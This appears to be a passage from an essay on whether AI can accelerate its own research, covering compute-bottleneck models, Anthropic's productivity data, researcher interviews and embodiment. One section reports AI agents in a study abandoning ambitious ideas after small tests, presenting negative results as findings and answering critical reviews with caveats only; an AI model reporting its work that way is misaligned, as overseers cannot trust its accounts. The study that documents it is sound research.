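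Training compute could be the part that stays fixed. Work by Gundlach and others suggests that most algorithmic progress so far has favoured large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this dependence on compute with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 10 and C reaches 100. Further improvements to the algorithms then have no effect unless compute increases.

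A more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern is that researchers looked for algorithms suited to ever larger models because companies kept building such models. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for different algorithms and find them. Past data can't show whether they would, because the supply of chips has never stopped growing.

### Narrow and broad capability

To keep the core loop going, a model has to be good at AI research, but it doesn't have to be good at nursing or plumbing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Of the two, only narrow capability appears in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate.

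Broad capability will also accelerate only if gains in efficiency keep carrying over to it. Suppose the total for algorithms is 1.2, but each 1 per cent rise in efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad capability to efficiency by 0.3 per cent. The total for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so its growth would slow even as improvement in algorithms accelerated.

Both sides of the dispute about embodiment tend to overlook the possibility that AI could speed up AI research without being generally intelligent. If general intelligence requires long practice with physical objects, a system without that practice would be less general, but it might still write excellent training code. The need for a body would then delay broad capability without slowing the feedback loop in AI research. A runaway improvement in algorithms also wouldn't prove that the system had become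 generally intelligent.

Progress in one kind of capability may soon spread to the other. A narrow system might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help a robot as much as a programmer. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slower progress in messier fields.

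### Loops that pay for more chips

So far the model has kept compute and data fixed, but revenue from capable AI models can buy more of both. Chips bought with that revenue are used to train better AI models, which bring in more revenue. The supply of compute and data, which was the bottleneck, then grows along with the system.

Chips bought in this way are now part of the loop rather than an outside input. The economic loops add to the core loop. If the core loop contributes 0.7, after an adjustment for the direct effect, and the economic loops contribute 0.4, the sum is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although neither contribution would be enough alone.

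According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. These figures don't measure the loop's strength, because investors have funded much of the spending in expectation of later profits.

Economic loops are slower than changes to code, because people have to build the factories, data centres and power stations. Local opposition can also stop construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If spending on AI keeps growing much faster than the economy, the size of the economy will eventually limit it.

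### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the core loop is today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and rewrite the condition as a product:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing devoted to improving it. They set the last term at 6.5, the number of points models have typically gained when training compute rose about 2.7-fold. They assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The product then exceeds 1 if each point adds at least 15 per cent to research effort.

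Nobody has measured the middle term, so they estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and its staff have since reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. At 15 per cent a point, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

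The estimate could be too high or too low. The staff probably exaggerated, and they were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research also depends on more than their output. If their output counted for half of research effort and experiments went no faster, a fourfold gain would only double the total, or add about 4 per cent a point. But 9 per cent is an average over a period when gains were rising, so the latest points may have added more. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

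The threshold is no more certain than the estimate, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the published rates that Cunningham and colleagues list differ widely. Repeating their calculation and changing only this rate gives the following results.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain per point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
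| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the calibration) | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough for AI research to accelerate by itself. The conclusion that this has not begun therefore depends on which estimate one trusts.

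Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists, wrote a note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In it, they call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

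The strength of the feedback depends heavily on whether researchers who have too few chips can make up for them by thinking harder, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or learning from smaller ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company will use 2 per cent more computing per researcher.

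The following illustration keeps compute fixed, gives compute and thinking equal weight, and multiplies only the amount of thinking.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the thinking | Research effort with 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as for the two processes, with the same ceiling of 2. There is no ceiling when σ is above 1.

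In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the simpler of their two models, σ is 2.58, so thinking can largely replace compute.

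The other model counts experiments close in size to the best current AI models. These experiments have become more expensive because AI models have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. In this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

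Under the result with σ above 1, software alone could drive an explosion, provided research doesn't get harder too quickly. Under the result with σ below 1, a software-only explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would not matter if the true fraction were the same for every company and year, but nobody knows whether it was. In the model with large experiments, the assumption holds the number of such experiments constant for a decade, although that number is one of the quantities whose effect the model is meant to measure.

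An AI system doing research might also be better than the people in the data at using small tests to predict what happens in a large model, which would in effect let it get more experiments out of the same chips. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts what happens in a large model, the computing for one large run is enough for a thousand tests. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to make such predictions as fixed.

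Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure how research progress depends on labour and computing by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic has begun to publish an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On the index's scale, an AI system leads if it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. One level down, it does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude worked at one of these two levels in more than 90 per cent of cases, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic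 measured.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the figures measure Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, the fixed-share formula gives an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. The actual effect may be larger, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise and correct it. Anthropic also compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages.

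Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives more direct evidence on productivity. In March 2026, the company polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

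The most impressive results come from tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another test, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two people closed 23 per cent in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

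Coding at Anthropic is now so fast that the limit is how quickly people can review what Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude also does some of the reviewing. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. So Claude can relieve some of the bottleneck it created, unlike the conveyor belt in Chollet's comparison.

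Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, because each person can direct far more work. This doesn't follow, because a tool that makes everyone four times as productive raises the speed of research only once. For the gains to compound, each new model would have to increase productivity again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

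### Two unpublished research questions

Success at tasks with a fixed score is weak evidence that a system can decide what to study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers, and the original researchers knew the subject well enough to judge the results.

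One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then graded its papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, giving the paper on personalities a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

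The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. They resolved every technical obstacle except one bug in the harness, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents began with reasonable ideas, rejected the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests, and then presented the negative results as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called it a "'proof by example' fallacy" to conclude that no signal exists because a few signals had failed.

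More feedback did not help. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and did not rethink the research. The reviewer might have rejected any paper, since it never reviewed a good one.

Chen and colleagues divide setting a research direction into verifying results and choosing what is worth evaluating. Better automatic reviewers would help with verification. The failures in these two cases suggest that an agent also needs to know what to do with a bad review.

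Each agent used less than half of the money available for running the model, so a shortage of that kind of compute can't explain the failures. Nothing in either project required a body. The agents seem to have lacked judgement, which a better model or harness might supply. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, they found nearly all the same failures.

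Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although both papers were so bad that this probably didn't change the outcome. Much stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since, so the result may soon be out of date. Nobody knows how much progress in AI requires open-ended research, as opposed to steady improvement on a known measure.

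Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks such judgement will remain the limit. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI will automate much engineering and routine optimisation, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, he argues, but few people could think of 300 or 400 tasks every day. Letting the agents choose their own tasks may not help much, because copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas. He also expects people to keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

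His point about similar ideas weakens Smith's argument that machines could achieve much more just by running more copies. But the point concerns current models, and developers might train agents to differ more from one another. It is also harder to apply to better models, which would do more than repeat the old ideas faster.

### Interviews with researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Sixteen of them discussed possible constraints on automated AI research.

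Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of the 11 regarded compute as an engineering problem that companies could overcome, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. One researcher at a leading AI company saw no limit except perhaps data, which they said "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Kirgis and colleagues found much the same division a year later.

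These counts include everyone who mentioned a limit, whether or not they considered it decisive. The sample was also not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers on topics such as the intelligence explosion and recruited others through personal recommendations. People who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to accept. Only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but that is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

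Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers know more about the latest systems but also have more reason to believe in them. One academic described scepticism as part of university culture, so neither group is free of bias.

### Which bottlenecks involve a body

The limits that economists, companies and researchers name have very different connections with the physical world.

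| Bottleneck | Connection with the physical world | Does it involve a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, electricity and data centres | People have to build them | No, although construction takes physical work |
| Large experiments and training runs | They run on computers but occupy scarce chips for long periods | No |
| Text, code and digital practice tasks | Only through the computers that store and run them | No |
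| Data on touch, movement or chemical reactions | Someone has to act on materials and measure what happens | Often, in the form of hands, robots or laboratory equipment |
| Choosing problems and reviewing results | None in principle | No, although people do much of it now |
| Money and public permission | Mainly social and political | No |

Most of these would limit a mind without a body just as much as one with a body. Robotics is the main exception because it depends on trials with real machines, so the need for bodies may slow self-improvement much more in robots than in language models. In Burtsev's model, infrastructure can similarly restrict how much capability a company deploys without directly changing whether the company's gains amplify.

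Bodies could still become important through the economic loops. If AI research came to depend on how quickly people can build chip factories and power stations, robots that were good at construction would relieve the bottleneck. Slow progress in robotics would then hold back AI research, even if no model needed a body to think.
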